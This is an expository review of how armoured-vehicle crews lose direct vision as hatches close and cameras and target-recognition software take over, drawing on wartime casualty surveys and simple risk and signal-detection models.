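# Human-machine teaming and the loss of direct visual control in armoured vehicles

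## How armoured crews see and shoot, and what automation takes over

A tank is a tracked, armoured vehicle with a large gun in a rotating turret. For most of the tank's history, crews found the enemy with their own eyes, either by putting their heads out of a hatch or by looking through thick glass with the hatches shut. Newer designs seat the whole crew low in the hull, where they watch camera video on screens and software helps them search it.

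Researchers discuss this division of work as human-machine teaming. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a partnership in which humans and machines pursue a shared objective through interaction and communication. The paper uses "autonomy" only for systems that operate without human intervention, and "automation" for those that depend on outside control. By these definitions, most of the machinery in today's tanks is automation.

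### The four-person crew and its windows

The American M1 Abrams carries the traditional crew of four. The driver sits alone in the front of the hull. The other three ride in the turret, with the gunner on the right towards the front, the commander behind the gunner, and the loader on the left. The commander directs the tank's movement, swings the gun roughly towards a target and gives the order to fire. The gunner searches through a magnifying sight, aims and shoots.

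The loader puts each shell into the gun by hand. According to the U.S. Army's *Tank Platoon* (2012), the loader also looks for targets, guards the rear and watches for aircraft and guided missiles until an engagement begins. The Army urged leaders to consider making their second most experienced soldier the loader, because the loader can both see around the tank and watch its digital displays.

Drones have added to the loader's work. The Army has since replaced the 2012 manual twice, and *Forging the Thunderbolt's Foundation* (Payne, 2025) lists defence against drones among the additions in the 2025 edition. Task & Purpose's *The Army has a novel solution to its drone problem* says every vehicle needs an "air guard", probably the loader, who watches the horizon and listens for drones with engines off and headgear removed. The air guard's head must therefore be outside the vehicle.

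From an open hatch, a commander can see roughly 200 degrees without turning the head, the full circle by turning the shoulders, and the sky. Shutting the hatches breaks this view into separate windows. The Singer Company's *Design Definition Study Report* (1978), written during the design of a crew simulator for the M60A3 tank, gives each window's field of view.

| Crew member | Device on the M60A3 | Magnification | Field of view in degrees |
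|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Each of three fixed periscopes | 1× | Up to 120 wide by 32 high |
| Driver | Night viewer | 1× | 45 by 38 |
| Loader | Rotating periscope | 1× | 72 by 26 |
| Gunner | Periscope, plain window | 1× | About 30 by 6 |
| Gunner | Periscope, day sight | 8× | 8 |
| Commander | Periscope, plain window | 1× | 60 by 28 |
| Commander | Periscope, day sight | 8× | 10 |
| Commander | Rangefinder sight | 6× or 12× | 10 or 5 |
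| Commander | Binoculars | 7× | 7.5 |
| Commander | Eight vision blocks | 1× | Full circle between them |

The exact figures are specific to the M60A3, an old tank, but any optical sight trades width of view against detail. The gunner's day sight covers 8 degrees, about one forty-fifth of the horizon. The driver can see the full 120 degrees only by moving his or her head behind the glass, and Singer's engineers estimated that drivers commonly use about 80 per cent of it. The commander's vision blocks, small slabs of thick glass around the hatch, together cover a full circle, but each is only a few inches high and parts of the tank obstruct some of them. The driver's arrangement has changed little in the M1. The explainer site HowStuffWorks describes three periscopes there, one of which the driver can swap for a night sensor.

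All of these windows give a poor view of the ground right beside the hull. Soldiers use the term "dead space" for the area a crew cannot see or cannot hit. The U.S. Army warned in 2012 that closing the hatches enlarges this space and leaves tanks vulnerable to infantry on foot.

Singer's engineers estimated the noise inside the M60A3 at about 110 decibels, with echoes that make it hard to tell where a sound comes from. They judged that closing the hatches blocked little outside noise. A crew on the move can therefore hear very little whether the hatches are open or closed, but the air guard's hearing is useful at a halt.

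All the glass in the table except the night devices gives direct vision, with no camera or screen between the eye and the scene. Indirect vision means looking at a screen or helmet display fed by cameras or thermal sensors. Gunners have used thermal sights for decades, so they relied partly on indirect vision long before anyone proposed seating a commander in the hull.

### One engagement, step by step

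When a tank is in a defensive position behind a low rise, with only its turret showing, the driver can see little but the bank in front. The gunner scans from ten o'clock to two o'clock through the sight. The loader watches the left half of the circle and the commander the right half, so more than one person is watching the arc where the enemy will probably appear.

Sensors changed how crews search before they changed any of the crew's other visual tasks. A thermal sight forms its picture from differences in heat, so it works in the dark and can show a warm engine hidden behind leaves. Cameras around the hull let the crew search every side at once. The trade magazine European Security & Defence describes several such systems, including BAE Systems' BattleView 360, which links a helmet eyepiece to the vehicle's cameras so that the wearer seems to look through the armour.

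Detection means noticing that something may be there without yet knowing what it is, as when the commander sees movement in a tree line two kilometres away. Aided target recognition software does this on a sensor image, marking possible targets and leaving the decision to a person. The same magazine article describes a product from the Israeli firm Computech International that marks objects in a stitched all-round picture and follows them as they move. Another, from the German firm Hensoldt, can reportedly make out a human figure, such as a sniper, at 300 metres. The magazine repeats the makers' descriptions and gives no test results, so it provides little evidence of how often the software is right.

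The commander turns the turret towards the trees. The gunner makes out a wheeled vehicle at low magnification, then switches to high magnification and sees that it is an enemy missile carrier. Crews often use the thermal channel for the first step, because it is better for finding vehicles, and the daylight channel for the second, because it is better for telling whose they are. Software that works from thermal images alone may therefore find vehicles very well but still be poor at telling friend from enemy.

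The crew then decides which target to engage first and whether to shoot at all. American crews have traditionally sorted targets into three classes. A target is "most dangerous" if it can destroy the tank and is firing, preparing to fire or aiming its weapon at the tank. It is "dangerous" if it can destroy the tank but is aiming elsewhere. Everything else is "least dangerous". Crews engage the classes in that order and, within each class, start with the nearest target.

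A computer could apply most of that rule, but the rest is harder to automate because it depends on the plan, which the picture doesn't show. A crew may identify a lone enemy scout beyond doubt and still hold its fire because the plan leaves the scout to another tank in an ambush position.

U.S. Army rules leave it to the commander to identify the enemy. The 2012 manual required every tank commander to confirm that a target was hostile before giving a fire command, the short spoken order that starts the shooting. *TC 3-20.31-120, Gunnery* (2025) repeats this requirement in the scripts that range staff read to crews during gunnery tests, to help prevent friendly fire. Scoring is less strict about target order. A crew that shoots the least dangerous target first gets no separate penalty, though the time it wastes lowers its score.

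Automation began with aiming. The M60A3 of 1978 had a laser rangefinder, which timed a pulse of light to the target and back. It was accurate to about 10 metres at distances from 200 metres to 5 kilometres. A ballistic computer combined the range with the type of shell, the crosswind and the air temperature. A stabiliser helped the gunner stay on target while the tank moved. The M1's computer also uses the gunner's tracking movement to calculate lead, the distance ahead of a moving target at which the gun must point.

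If the gunner swings quickly from one target to another, the computer can treat the swing as target motion, so the gunner has to remember to clear the old lead before firing. With an automatic tracker, the gunner no longer has to follow the target by hand. The gunner marks the target once and the software keeps the sight on it, so the gunner's task shifts towards checking that the tracker is still following the right target.

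Several armies automated loading decades ago. Soviet designers dropped the human loader from the T-64 in the 1960s, and the French Leclerc also has an automatic loader and a crew of three. The machine lifts and rams the ammunition, but a human loader also watches the area to the tank's left and listens for drones. Without a human loader, other crew members or cameras must take over that watch.

After firing, the crew assesses whether the round hit, whether it did enough damage, and whether there is another target. The driver helps by watching where rounds land, and a second tank may hold its fire to observe. Sensors also help, but mostly people still judge whether a target is finished.

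Real engagements skip steps. A tank crew that comes out of a narrow pass and meets an enemy tank at 500 metres fires almost as soon as it sees the target. A platoon that suspects an enemy is on a hill may fire at the hill to find out, without having identified a target. The US Army now teaches every direct-fire crew, squad and small unit one standard process, the "direct fire kill chain". Soldier Systems Daily's *US Army Releases TC 3-20.31-040 Direct Fire Kill Chain* describes it as an ongoing series of connected tasks.

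Active protection systems already run nearly the whole chain without a person. They detect an incoming missile or rocket and fire at it automatically, since the crew would have no time to decide. Crews accept this because nobody could mistake a missile in flight for a friendly vehicle. Shooting at vehicles and people again raises the problem of identifying the target.

### Two different losses

People often speak of cameras and target-finding software as one change. They take different things away from a crew.

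A crew behind closed hatches with plain cameras and no software has lost its direct view of the world. The camera image may be narrower, flatter or less sharp than what the eye would see, or delayed. But the crew still decides where to look and what matters, and makes every detection itself.

A commander standing in an open hatch still has a full direct view while software scans for targets through the gun sight. But the software takes over at least part of the commander's own search and choice. When it announces a target on the left, it draws the commander's attention there, and something on the right may pass unnoticed. Commanders have always been able to direct gunners in a similar way, by swinging the turret and telling them what to shoot, but now a machine may do the same to the commander.

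An unmanned turret carries the gun and sensors but no people. A crew whose vehicle combines one with aided target recognition loses the direct view from the turret and also hands part of the search to software. If the crew misses an enemy, the cause could be a poor picture or misplaced trust in the software. Better cameras help with the first problem, while the second calls for better software, different training or a different rule about who searches where. A trial that introduces screens and software together cannot show which of them caused any harm or benefit.

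### Why designers accept them

Crews are losing the direct view mainly because of weight. Armour has to cover the space in which people sit, and its weight grows with the surface of that space. Shrinking a crew compartment by a fifth in every direction would reduce its surface to 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8) of the original, and the weight of its armour would fall by the same proportion if the thickness stayed the same. Designers can keep the vehicle lighter or use the saved weight for thicker plate. People in a turret need headroom, seats and room to move around the gun, so taking them out saves a good deal of protected volume. The US Army's M1E3 tank and XM30 infantry vehicle prototypes follow this approach.

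A smaller crew also puts fewer people at risk in each vehicle. An automatic loader replaces one crew member, and some designers want to cut the crew further. A second article in European Security & Defence cites Israel's Carmel programme, which aims to give a smaller-than-usual crew data that computers have gathered and sorted.

Shell fragments, bullets and blast can hit anyone standing in an open hatch, and commanders have suffered heavy casualties this way. In an unmanned turret design, the crew can also sit behind a bulkhead, apart from the ammunition. Chemical agents are another reason to close the hatches, because a sealed compartment can hold clean, filtered air at slightly raised pressure, whereas a commander in an open hatch would need a mask, which also narrows the view. Lasers are a reason to give up direct-view optics as well as open hatches. A strong beam that enters an optical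 sight can injure the eye behind it. If the sight is a camera, the beam may ruin the camera but does not reach the eyes of the person at the screen.

Closing the hatches has drawbacks besides the restricted view. Singer's engineers expected heat and gun fumes to build up inside a closed M60A3 in combat, though they had not experienced this themselves because the hatches were open during their visits. Roof cameras make a vehicle taller and easier to spot, as the European Security & Defence article notes. Every added sensor also gives the operator more to take in.

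That last drawback explains why designers also accept the loss of search. Four people with their heads up can divide the horizon among them, but two or three inside a hull cannot constantly watch pictures from every side while driving and fighting the vehicle. The obvious answer is software that watches for them. The two losses are separate in principle, but losing direct vision creates much of the demand for automated search.

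### Awareness, trust and control

A crew stands to lose what is usually called situational awareness. The standard account, which goes back to the engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what it will do next. A commander reaches the first level by noticing dust behind a ridge, and the second by realising that no friendly unit is there, so the dust must come from an enemy column. The commander reaches the third by working out that the column will get to a gap in the ridge in a minute, and turns the gun to the gap.

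The trade press uses the term less consistently. The first European Security & Defence article lists perception, understanding and anticipation, which matches Endsley, but the second lists understanding, assessment and decision-making. This difference affects measurement because a commander may understand a situation perfectly and still decide badly. A score that combines understanding with decision-making does not show whether the problem was a poor view or poor judgement.

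The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is one of two common measures of situation awareness. The experimenter freezes a simulation, blanks the screens and asks the participant factual questions, such as where the nearest enemy vehicle is, which way it is moving and whether it will be able to see the participant in a minute's time. The simulator records the true answers, so the experimenter can mark the replies right or wrong.

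In SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, operators rate themselves afterwards. The short version asks how much the situation demanded of their attention (D), how much attention they had to give (S) and how well they understood what was going on (U), and combines the ratings as

awareness = U − (D − S).

A gunner who rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 4 scores 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. But a gunner who never noticed the missile team on the left may sincerely rate their understanding as high, because they don't know they missed anything. SAGAT would reveal the error if the experimenter asked about the left, but it requires a simulation that can be paused and relies on the gunner's memory.

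Trust is the attitude that a system will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is acting on the system's output. A gunner may have little trust in the target-finding software and still fire at what it marks because there is no time to look for anything else. Another may trust it highly but ignore it because the platoon leader has ordered a search by eye. A questionnaire can measure trust, but measuring reliance requires a record of what the gunner did. Chen and colleagues describe trust in automation as an agent's reliability in uncertain conditions, which makes trust a property of the machine rather than the person. It seems better to keep a person's trust separate from a machine's reliability, since the interesting cases are those where the two do not match.

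A crew's trust in a system is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability. If software finds vehicles well in open desert but badly among warm rocks and trees, a gunner with calibrated trust relies on it in the desert and searches unaided in the woods. The kind of error also matters, because crews develop different habits in response to false alarms than to misses.

Supervisory control means setting goals for an automated system, watching it and stepping in when necessary, instead of operating it by hand. A soldier in a crewed vehicle might give a robotic combat vehicle (an uncrewed and usually armed ground vehicle) a route to a hilltop, watch its progress on a screen and take the controls when it stops at a ditch. The soldier drives for perhaps a minute in the hour, and the difficulty is knowing when to take over.

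### The evidence and its weak points

Combat records are the only evidence from crews who faced real enemies and could die from their mistakes. But commanders opened or closed their hatches for reasons such as terrain, artillery fire or habit, which also affected who was hit. A difference in casualties between crews with open and closed hatches may therefore not be due to the hatches alone.

Mathematical models can compare choices that no army would test on real crews. Their results depend on inputs such as the chance of being hit in an open hatch, and those inputs are often guesses.

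Controlled experiments come closest to isolating a cause, because the experimenter can change the screen and keep everything else the same. But they lack realism, because the participants may not be tank crews, the tasks are short, and missing an enemy in a simulator puts the participant in no danger.

Field trials and surveys involve soldiers using working machines in real terrain, but usually with few crews and unfinished equipment. Surveys also record what soldiers think of a system, which may differ from how well they fight with it.

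Systems in service show that a machine can be used outside the laboratory and that an army was willing to pay for it. But makers and armies choose what to publish about these systems, and they seldom publish how often a crew missed something.

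## Combat records on open and closed hatches

### Wartime studies of the view from inside

During the Second World War, the work of the US Army's Armored Medical Research Laboratory at Fort Knox, Kentucky, included a project on vision in tanks. *Driver's Vision in Landing Vehicle Tractor* (1944), a report from that project, concerns a vehicle closely related to the tank, an amphibious tracked carrier that took troops through the surf to a beach.

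The craft's driver saw out in three different ways during a single landing. He set out with the overhead hatch open, his seat raised and his head outside. Then he lowered the seat, shut the overhead hatch, opened another hatch in front of him and tilted the periscope out of the way. For the last stretch he shut the front hatch too and used the periscope, which gave him only a small field of view. There, a moment's loss of power or steering could let the waves swing the craft sideways or throw it end over end. The driver therefore had his worst view when he most needed to hold the craft square to the waves, and he had just been busy with hatches and seat levers.

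Battle losses had reached as much as half of the landing craft. The laboratory believed that poor vision and the distraction of changing over caused a large proportion of them, but the report contains no count of losses by cause.

The laboratory wanted to replace the periscope with three vision blocks that covered more than 180 degrees. It also proposed a hatch that the driver could fix a few inches open, letting him see out by straightening his back while most of the armour stayed in front of him. Tank vision blocks let a driver look only 5 to 10 degrees downwards. Tilting them by another 7.5 degrees would increase this to between 12.5 and 17.5 degrees but sacrifice some protection against bullets.

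L. S. Tolokonnikov, a Soviet engineer-major, compared the observation devices of eleven Soviet, British and American tanks of the same war. His comparison is on Tank Archives, a website of translated military documents. He reported that a driver could not see the ground within 2.5 to 4 metres of a light tank, or within 6 to 10 metres of a heavy one. From the turret, this dead space extended 3 to 30 metres, depending on the tank and the device.

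Tolokonnikov ranked the KV-1S, a Soviet heavy tank, first. Its commander had a cupola, a small raised housing on the turret roof, with five periscopes around it. The T-34's commander had only two sights and two slits in the turret sides. Tolokonnikov wanted all-round vision for the commander of every medium and heavy tank, provided the commander did not also have to work the gun.

He also found that crews of three of the British and American tanks frequently left observation devices unused in battle because the devices had too little protection. In another, the American M3 Medium, the driver had to turn away from driving to replace a periscope hit by a bullet. Swivelling periscopes were little help to drivers, who needed their hands for the controls. Counting the observation devices on a drawing therefore exaggerates what a crew with closed hatches saw in combat, and the same caution probably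 applies to counting cameras.

### Who was hit in the Second World War

Neither study linked a poor view to a particular death or wound. To find that link, one needs the casualty surveys, but the largest of them counted tanks instead of people. *Survey of Allied Tank Casualties in World War II* (Cook and Naisawald, 1951) drew 12,140 tanks from American, British, Canadian and French records. It counted a tank as a casualty if it was unavailable to fight or move, whether because of enemy fire, a breakdown or soft ground. If a sniper killed the commander but the tank could still drive and shoot, the tank was not a casualty by that definition.

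The American historian Trevor Dupuy calculated crew losses for 898 tanks that the US First Army lost between June 1944 and May 1945. Woodford (2016) summarises the results in *U.S. Tank Losses and Crew Casualties in World War II*. On average, one crew member was killed or wounded per lost tank, which was roughly one in five of the 4,400 or so crew members involved. Infantry rockets caused 13 per cent of the tank losses but 21 per cent of the crew losses. The 40 per cent of tanks that burned had an average of 1.28 casualties each, against 0.78 in the others. The risk of fire gave crews a reason besides the view to leave a hatch open, because they might need to get out quickly.

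Dupuy found that casualties fell evenly across the crew positions. This is good evidence about what happens inside a tank when something penetrates it, but weak evidence that commanders risked little by putting their heads out, because every tank in the sample was a lost tank. Gunfire accounted for most of the losses, and a shell that comes through the armour hits whoever is in its path, head out or not. Such a count would not include a commander hit by a mortar fragment in a tank that drove on, which is the kind of casualty an open hatch makes more likely.

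Two British army doctors, Captains H. B. Wright and R. D. Harkness, collected more detailed records. Their paper of March 1945, *The Distribution of Casualties Amongst the Crews of Cromwells and Shermans*, recorded crew members' injuries, their positions in the tank at the time and what had happened to the tank. Their *Casualties Among Tank Crews in 11th Armoured Division in Operation Veritable* gave case histories of 26 tanks damaged in an offensive that spring, with diagrams of where shots had landed. A wider survey, *A survey of casualties amongst armoured Units in N.W. Europe*, followed in 1946.

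*The British late war tank casualty survey wo 205/1165 a data dump*, a forum post by an amateur researcher, compiles entries from the 1946 survey. The entries note the hits on each tank, whether it burned, and which crew members were killed, wounded or unhurt. Because they include the unhurt, they can be used to calculate a casualty rate for each seat. The compiler, who admits to not having double-checked the work, warns that such rates mislead in small samples because they depend heavily on where the shots landed. A few extra hits on the turret would raise the turret crew's rate even if they had taken no extra risks. Because the March 1945 paper covered tanks damaged by enemy action, it too would tend to leave out commanders shot in undamaged tanks.

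*Casualty Status*, a report on work by the US Naval Health Research Center and its partners, examined a more recent set of wrecks in much the same way. All 25 were vehicles of one type that had suffered catastrophic damage, and in ten of them nobody was killed or wounded. The researchers also compared injuries by crew position, but only 15 vehicles had casualties, so a few hits could change which seat looked most dangerous.

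### Israeli commanders in 1967 and 1973

Israeli tank commanders are known for fighting with their heads out of the hatch. In Breach Bang Clear's *Syrian Lessons on Tank Warfare*, a former American tank crewman recalls that his unit spoke admiringly of the habit, and says the view from a closed tank is terrible.

The most striking casualty figures come from the war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, but they are poorly sourced. *Yom Kippur War, 50th Anniversary, Remembering the Carnage of Armor* (2023) is a blog post by a veteran who attended the US Army's Armor School at Fort Knox in 1975. Instructors there taught that commanders made up 60 per cent of the casualties among Israeli tank crews, gunners 25 per cent, loaders 10 per cent and drivers 5 per cent. The commanders had reportedly suffered fatal head injuries and severe wounds to the face and neck. The veteran was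 recalling these figures 48 years later, and the post cites no Israeli count to support them. They are better evidence of what the US Army believed about open hatches than of the true percentages.

Even if the percentages are roughly right, they reflect more than whether a hatch was open. Commanders were hit twelve times as often as drivers, but when a tank is behind a low rise, the driver is protected by a bank of earth as well as a closed hatch. The gunner is a fairer comparison because both sit in the turret, with the gunner under the armour. The commander's share is 2.4 times the gunner's. Hatches don't explain every difference even within the turret, because the loader also had one and was hit less often than the gunner.

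Published counts by rank are firmer, but they don't isolate tank commanders. JTA's *Israeli war dead number 2521*, a news agency report, counted 606 officers among the Israeli dead of 1973, or 24 per cent. In the Six-Day War of 1967, officers were 157 of the 776 dead, or 20 per cent. Both figures cover every branch of the forces, including infantry and others who had no hatch to stand in. They also miss many tank commanders, because the Israeli army gives that job to sergeants as well as officers.

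Individual accounts help explain what a crew gained and lost. In one published by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), a crewman on the Golan Heights heard small clicks and thought pins were working loose in the tank's tracks. When he asked to stop and check, a man above him shouted down that the noise was bullets.

The Jerusalem Post's *The IDF's failure to mobilize the reserves* describes how machine-gun fire killed a tank officer named Yakir on the same front. He was very probably exposed, since machine-gun bullets do not go through a tank's armour. A sergeant in another tank told Yakir's gunner to tie the body to the gunner's chair and take command from the turret. The gunner therefore had to leave the gun to replace Yakir as commander.

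The Israeli army knew about such losses and kept the practice. *The Decisiveness of Israeli Small-Unit Leadership*, a US Army thesis on the Golan battle, explains the reasons for leading from the front. Commanders at the front could see where the pressure was greatest and send the last reserves there in time. They had the authority to do so without waiting for permission, and their presence steadied the soldiers. But when Lieutenant Colonel Avigdor Kahalani gathered his officers during a lull in the fighting, he found that fewer than half of his original company and platoon commanders were left.

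The thesis is about where officers placed themselves on the battlefield, not whether they opened the hatch, and a commander can lead a column with the hatch shut. Its argument about sight still supports an open hatch, because an officer who must notice an opportunity and exploit it at once, while keeping track of several other tanks, loses a great deal by looking through a few inches of glass. Its argument about steadying the soldiers gives little support, since Kahalani walked among the tanks during lulls and relied on a calm voice over the radio while they fought.

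Syrian tanks had night sights and the Israeli Centurions did not, so Israeli crews let the Syrians come within 500 metres and then lit them with spotlights. The lack of night sights also strengthened the case for open hatches, because the optics inside gave a Centurion commander little help in the dark.

The army also prepared for its commanders to be hit. It explained the purpose of each plan to the lowest levels, and sergeants took over platoons and companies when officers were killed or wounded, so units could survive the loss of their commanders. But the thesis explains a victory by the winning side's habits, and no comparable Israeli battalion fought with its hatches closed. The battle therefore cannot show how much of the success came from commanders looking out of open hatches and how much from training, terrain or Syrian mistakes.

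The ethos persisted after the war. In the 2014 fighting in Gaza, 44 per cent of 64 Israeli soldiers killed held command positions, and one in five of the battalion and brigade commanders on the ground was wounded. Ginsburg (2014), in *The Perils of Israel's 'Follow Me!' Ethos*, took these figures from the army's magazine and quoted an Israeli military researcher who did not find them unusual. The figures cover all arms, as do the officer counts for 1967 and 1973.

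### Rocket grenades and drones

City fighting puts the enemy close to the tank, often above it, and gives the crew good reasons both to look out and to stay inside. On 4 April 2003 a company of US Marine tanks drove through smoke into an ambush at At Tuwayhah in Iraq. A rocket-propelled grenade struck the open turret hatch of the leading tank. According to The State Press's *Marines stand their ground as ambush rages on* (2003), the hatch deflected the blast into the loader's open hatch beside it, killing the loader, Corporal Bernard Gooden.

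Stars and Stripes' *Cramped quarters for Iraq tank crew* describes American commanders and loaders in Iraq who could choose to ride partly exposed, in body armour, while the driver and gunner stayed inside. Such a choice depends on the road, the heat and what the commander expects ahead.

Small drones made the choice harder because they attack from overhead. A grenade that would do little to a closed turret roof can kill several people if it falls through a hatch. Ukrainian operators dropped grenades on Russian tanks this way, and Hamas copied the method when it attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. A press report reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2023) mentions footage of a drone's grenade hitting an Israeli Merkava tank. An Israeli general said that some tanks on the border had taken two or three hits and that none was destroyed. So the tanks withstood the attacks fairly well, which makes an open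 hatch one of the better targets for a drone operator.

Within about a week of the attack, some Israeli Merkava tanks had slatted canopies over their turrets. Binnie (2023), writing for the defence publisher Janes, described a photograph of one company in which 11 of 13 tanks had the new canopy and all 13 had an active protection system. Other units massing at the border had no canopies. Unlike a closed hatch, a canopy may still allow the commander to look out beneath it, although the slats obstruct the view of the sky.

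From 2024, Russian troops in Ukraine built metal sheds over entire tanks, which soldiers and journalists nicknamed "turtle tanks". The shed protected the roof from small drones, but it blocked most of the crew's view and often kept the turret from turning. Crews usually accepted these limits in order to lead other vehicles along a known route.

By contrast, the US Army's plan for an air guard keeps somebody's head outside. Whether the air guard prevents more casualties than the open hatch causes depends on how often a person hears or sees a small drone in time to respond. Combat videos can't be used to estimate this because drone operators choose which clips to publish. They show the grenade that went through the hatch and leave out the ones that missed and the attacks they called off because every hatch was shut.

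Crews also fail with their hatches closed. Hamas has released videos of fighters running up to Israeli tanks in Gaza and placing explosives on them by hand, inside the dead space that Tolokonnikov measured eighty years earlier. These clips are as selective as the drone footage. Shephard Media's *Israel turns to advanced situational awareness systems* reports that existing systems have at times given commanders too little support in Ukraine and Gaza, especially in cities. The article is about Israeli companies that sell a remedy, so it can be expected to stress the problem, but crews and engineers have made similar complaints about closed tanks since 1944.

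### Why the counts cannot settle the question

Even with perfect records of every casualty and every hatch, an army could draw the wrong conclusion, because crews open and close their hatches in response to danger. In the invented figures below, an open hatch doubles a commander's risk both in quiet conditions and under shelling, but commanders mostly look out when it is quiet and shut the hatch when shells fall.

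| Conditions | Hours open | Casualties, open | Hours closed | Casualties, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 90,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 5 |
| Under shelling | 10,000 | 200 | 90,000 | 900 |
| Total | 100,000 | 290 | 100,000 | 905 |

Closing the hatch halves the danger, but it appears to triple it in the totals because most of the closed hours were spent under fire. If commanders instead follow the Israeli custom of putting their heads out in the fiercest fighting, the totals will exaggerate the danger of the open hatch. To correct for either error, an analyst needs to know how dangerous each hour was apart from the hatch, which none of the wartime surveys set out to record.

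The benefits of looking out are even harder to count. *Your Tanks Cannot Hide*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that in the Second World War the gunner who saw, fired and hit first was likely to win, except against the most heavily armoured tanks. A commander who spots an anti-tank gun from the hatch and reverses behind a house may have saved the tank and its crew, but the event does not appear in casualty records because nobody was hurt and the tank was not hit.

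If each lost tank means one crew casualty, which is roughly Dupuy's average, then looking out prevents as many crew casualties as it causes when it saves one tank for every commander killed or wounded, and the army also keeps the tank. If it saves only one tank for every three commanders hit, it increases crew casualties. Combat records don't show how many tanks are saved per commander hit, so any numerical model of exposure has to assume a ratio. Vehicles that automatically logged hatch position would at least provide the hours of exposure, though not what the commander saw during them.

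## Models of the choice to look out, to trust an alert and to supervise

### When an open hatch prevents more casualties than it causes

With no combat figures for the benefit of looking out, a model of the choice has to start from assumed numbers. Let h be the commander's hourly chance of being hit with the hatch open. Let d be the fall in the hourly chance of losing the vehicle because the commander sees more, n the number of people in the crew, and f the share of them killed or wounded when they lose a vehicle. Looking out reduces casualties if

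d × f × n > h.

This example uses the invented inputs h = 0.002, d = 0.004, n = 4 and f = 0.25. In a thousand hours, open hatches cause two casualties among commanders and save four vehicles. Each lost vehicle means one casualty, roughly Dupuy's average, so looking out prevents four casualties and causes two.

Cameras restore part of the view that a commander loses under armour. If they recover 60 per cent of the advantage of an open hatch, the benefit of opening it falls from 0.004 to 0.0016. That is less than h (0.002), so the commander should close the hatch. With these inputs, the break-even point is 50 per cent recovery, so the cameras don't have to be as good as the eye. In a less dangerous place, where h is only 0.0005, the break-even point rises to 87.5 per cent.

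The table varies the inputs, all of them invented.

| Case | h | d | f | n | d × f × n | Better hatch position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.004 | Open |
| Cameras recover 60 per cent | 0.002 | 0.0016 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.0016 | Closed |
| Drones attack open hatches | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.004 | Closed |
| Same, but a lookout often spots them in time | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.008 | Open |
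| Crew of two | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.002 | No difference |
| Crew of two in a protected capsule | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.0008 | Closed |

Drones that drop grenades through hatches raise h. They also raise d if an air guard notices them in time. They could raise or lower f, because one drone may only break a track while another penetrates the thin roof above several people.

A smaller crew reduces n, so saving the vehicle protects fewer people. A capsule that keeps the crew away from the ammunition reduces f. Both changes favour closing the hatch. But d may also rise, because a crew of two behind closed hatches can spare fewer people to keep watch than a crew of four. Simulator experiments on two-person crews are relevant to this.

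The model counts every casualty equally, although a crew that loses its commander fights worse afterwards, and it gives the vehicle no value. If an army would accept one extra casualty to save one vehicle, the benefit becomes d × (f × n + 1). In the 60 per cent camera case, this doubles the benefit to 0.0032, so the hatch should stay open after all. The answer can therefore depend as much on what the army values as on the cameras. The model also leaves out the benefit to other tanks of what the commander sees, and it uses hourly averages, although a commander can open the hatch for only ten seconds at a corner.

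The hardest input to estimate is the share of the advantage that cameras recover, because it depends on more than field of view. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, review an account of awareness as a cycle in which people's expectations direct where they look, and what they find changes those expectations. Having to choose a camera before looking may break that cycle for a commander, even if the cameras cover all 360 degrees.

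A simulator could test this part of the model by putting crews through the same ambushes under three conditions: hatch open, hatch closed with only glass to look through, and hatch closed with cameras. If the crews with open hatches lost as many vehicles as the others, d would be zero and, under the model, there would be no reason to look out. A simulator can't measure h, which has to be estimated from combat.

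### Rare enemies and frequent false alarms

Target-finding software scores each object in an image for how much it resembles an enemy, and marks the object if the score passes a threshold set by the designer. A warm rock sometimes scores higher than a half-hidden tank, so no threshold separates hostile from harmless objects perfectly. Signal detection theory describes such a system by its threshold and its sensitivity, which is the distance between the typical scores of hostile and harmless objects, relative to how widely the scores spread. A better sensor can raise sensitivity and so reduce both false alarms and misses, while moving the threshold reduces one but increases the other.

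Suppose, again with invented inputs, that one object in 50 is hostile and that the software marks 90 per cent of hostile objects and 5 per cent of harmless ones. Among 1,000 objects, 20 are hostile, and the software marks 18 of them. It also marks 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so 18 of its 67 marks, about 27 per cent, are correct. On a range where half the objects were hostile, about 95 per cent of the same software's marks would be correct.

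In the next table, the sensitivity is the same as in this example and only the threshold changes. The table covers 10,000 objects, of which 200 are hostile, and assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Hostile objects marked | Hostile objects missed | Harmless objects marked | Share of marks that are real | Chance that an unmarked object is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
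| 198 | 2 | About 2,690 | 7% | 0.03% |
| 180 | 20 | 490 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 160 | 40 | About 180 | 47% | 0.4% |
| 120 | 80 | About 37 | 76% | 0.8% |

A designer who fears missing a tank will choose the top row, and thirteen in fourteen of the marks the crew sees will be wrong. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called the neglect of automation disuse. They traced much of it to false alarms, which often occur because the designer set the threshold without considering how rare the real event was. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that the operator stops monitoring it properly or makes biased decisions.

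False alarms and misses should damage different behaviours. Let p be the share of objects that are hostile, H the share of hostile objects marked and F the share of harmless objects marked. By Bayes' rule,

chance that a marked object is hostile = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

chance that an unmarked object is hostile = p(1 − H) / (p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − F)).

A gunner who sees a mark needs the first of these numbers to decide whether to act on it. Halving the false alarms in the example, from 5 to 2.5 per cent, raises that number from 27 to 42 per cent, while halving the misses raises it only to 28 per cent. A gunner who sees no mark needs the second number to decide whether to relax and attend to something else. Halving the misses halves this number, but halving the false alarms hardly changes it. So a gunner who reasons correctly will respond to false alarms by acting less readily on marks, and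 to misses by searching harder when no mark appears.

Whether to act on a mark also depends on how much time the action takes and what harm it could do. If 27 per cent of marks show real enemies, a gunner has to check between three and four marks to find each one, which may be well worth a few seconds per mark. Firing at marks without checking would mostly hit harmless objects.

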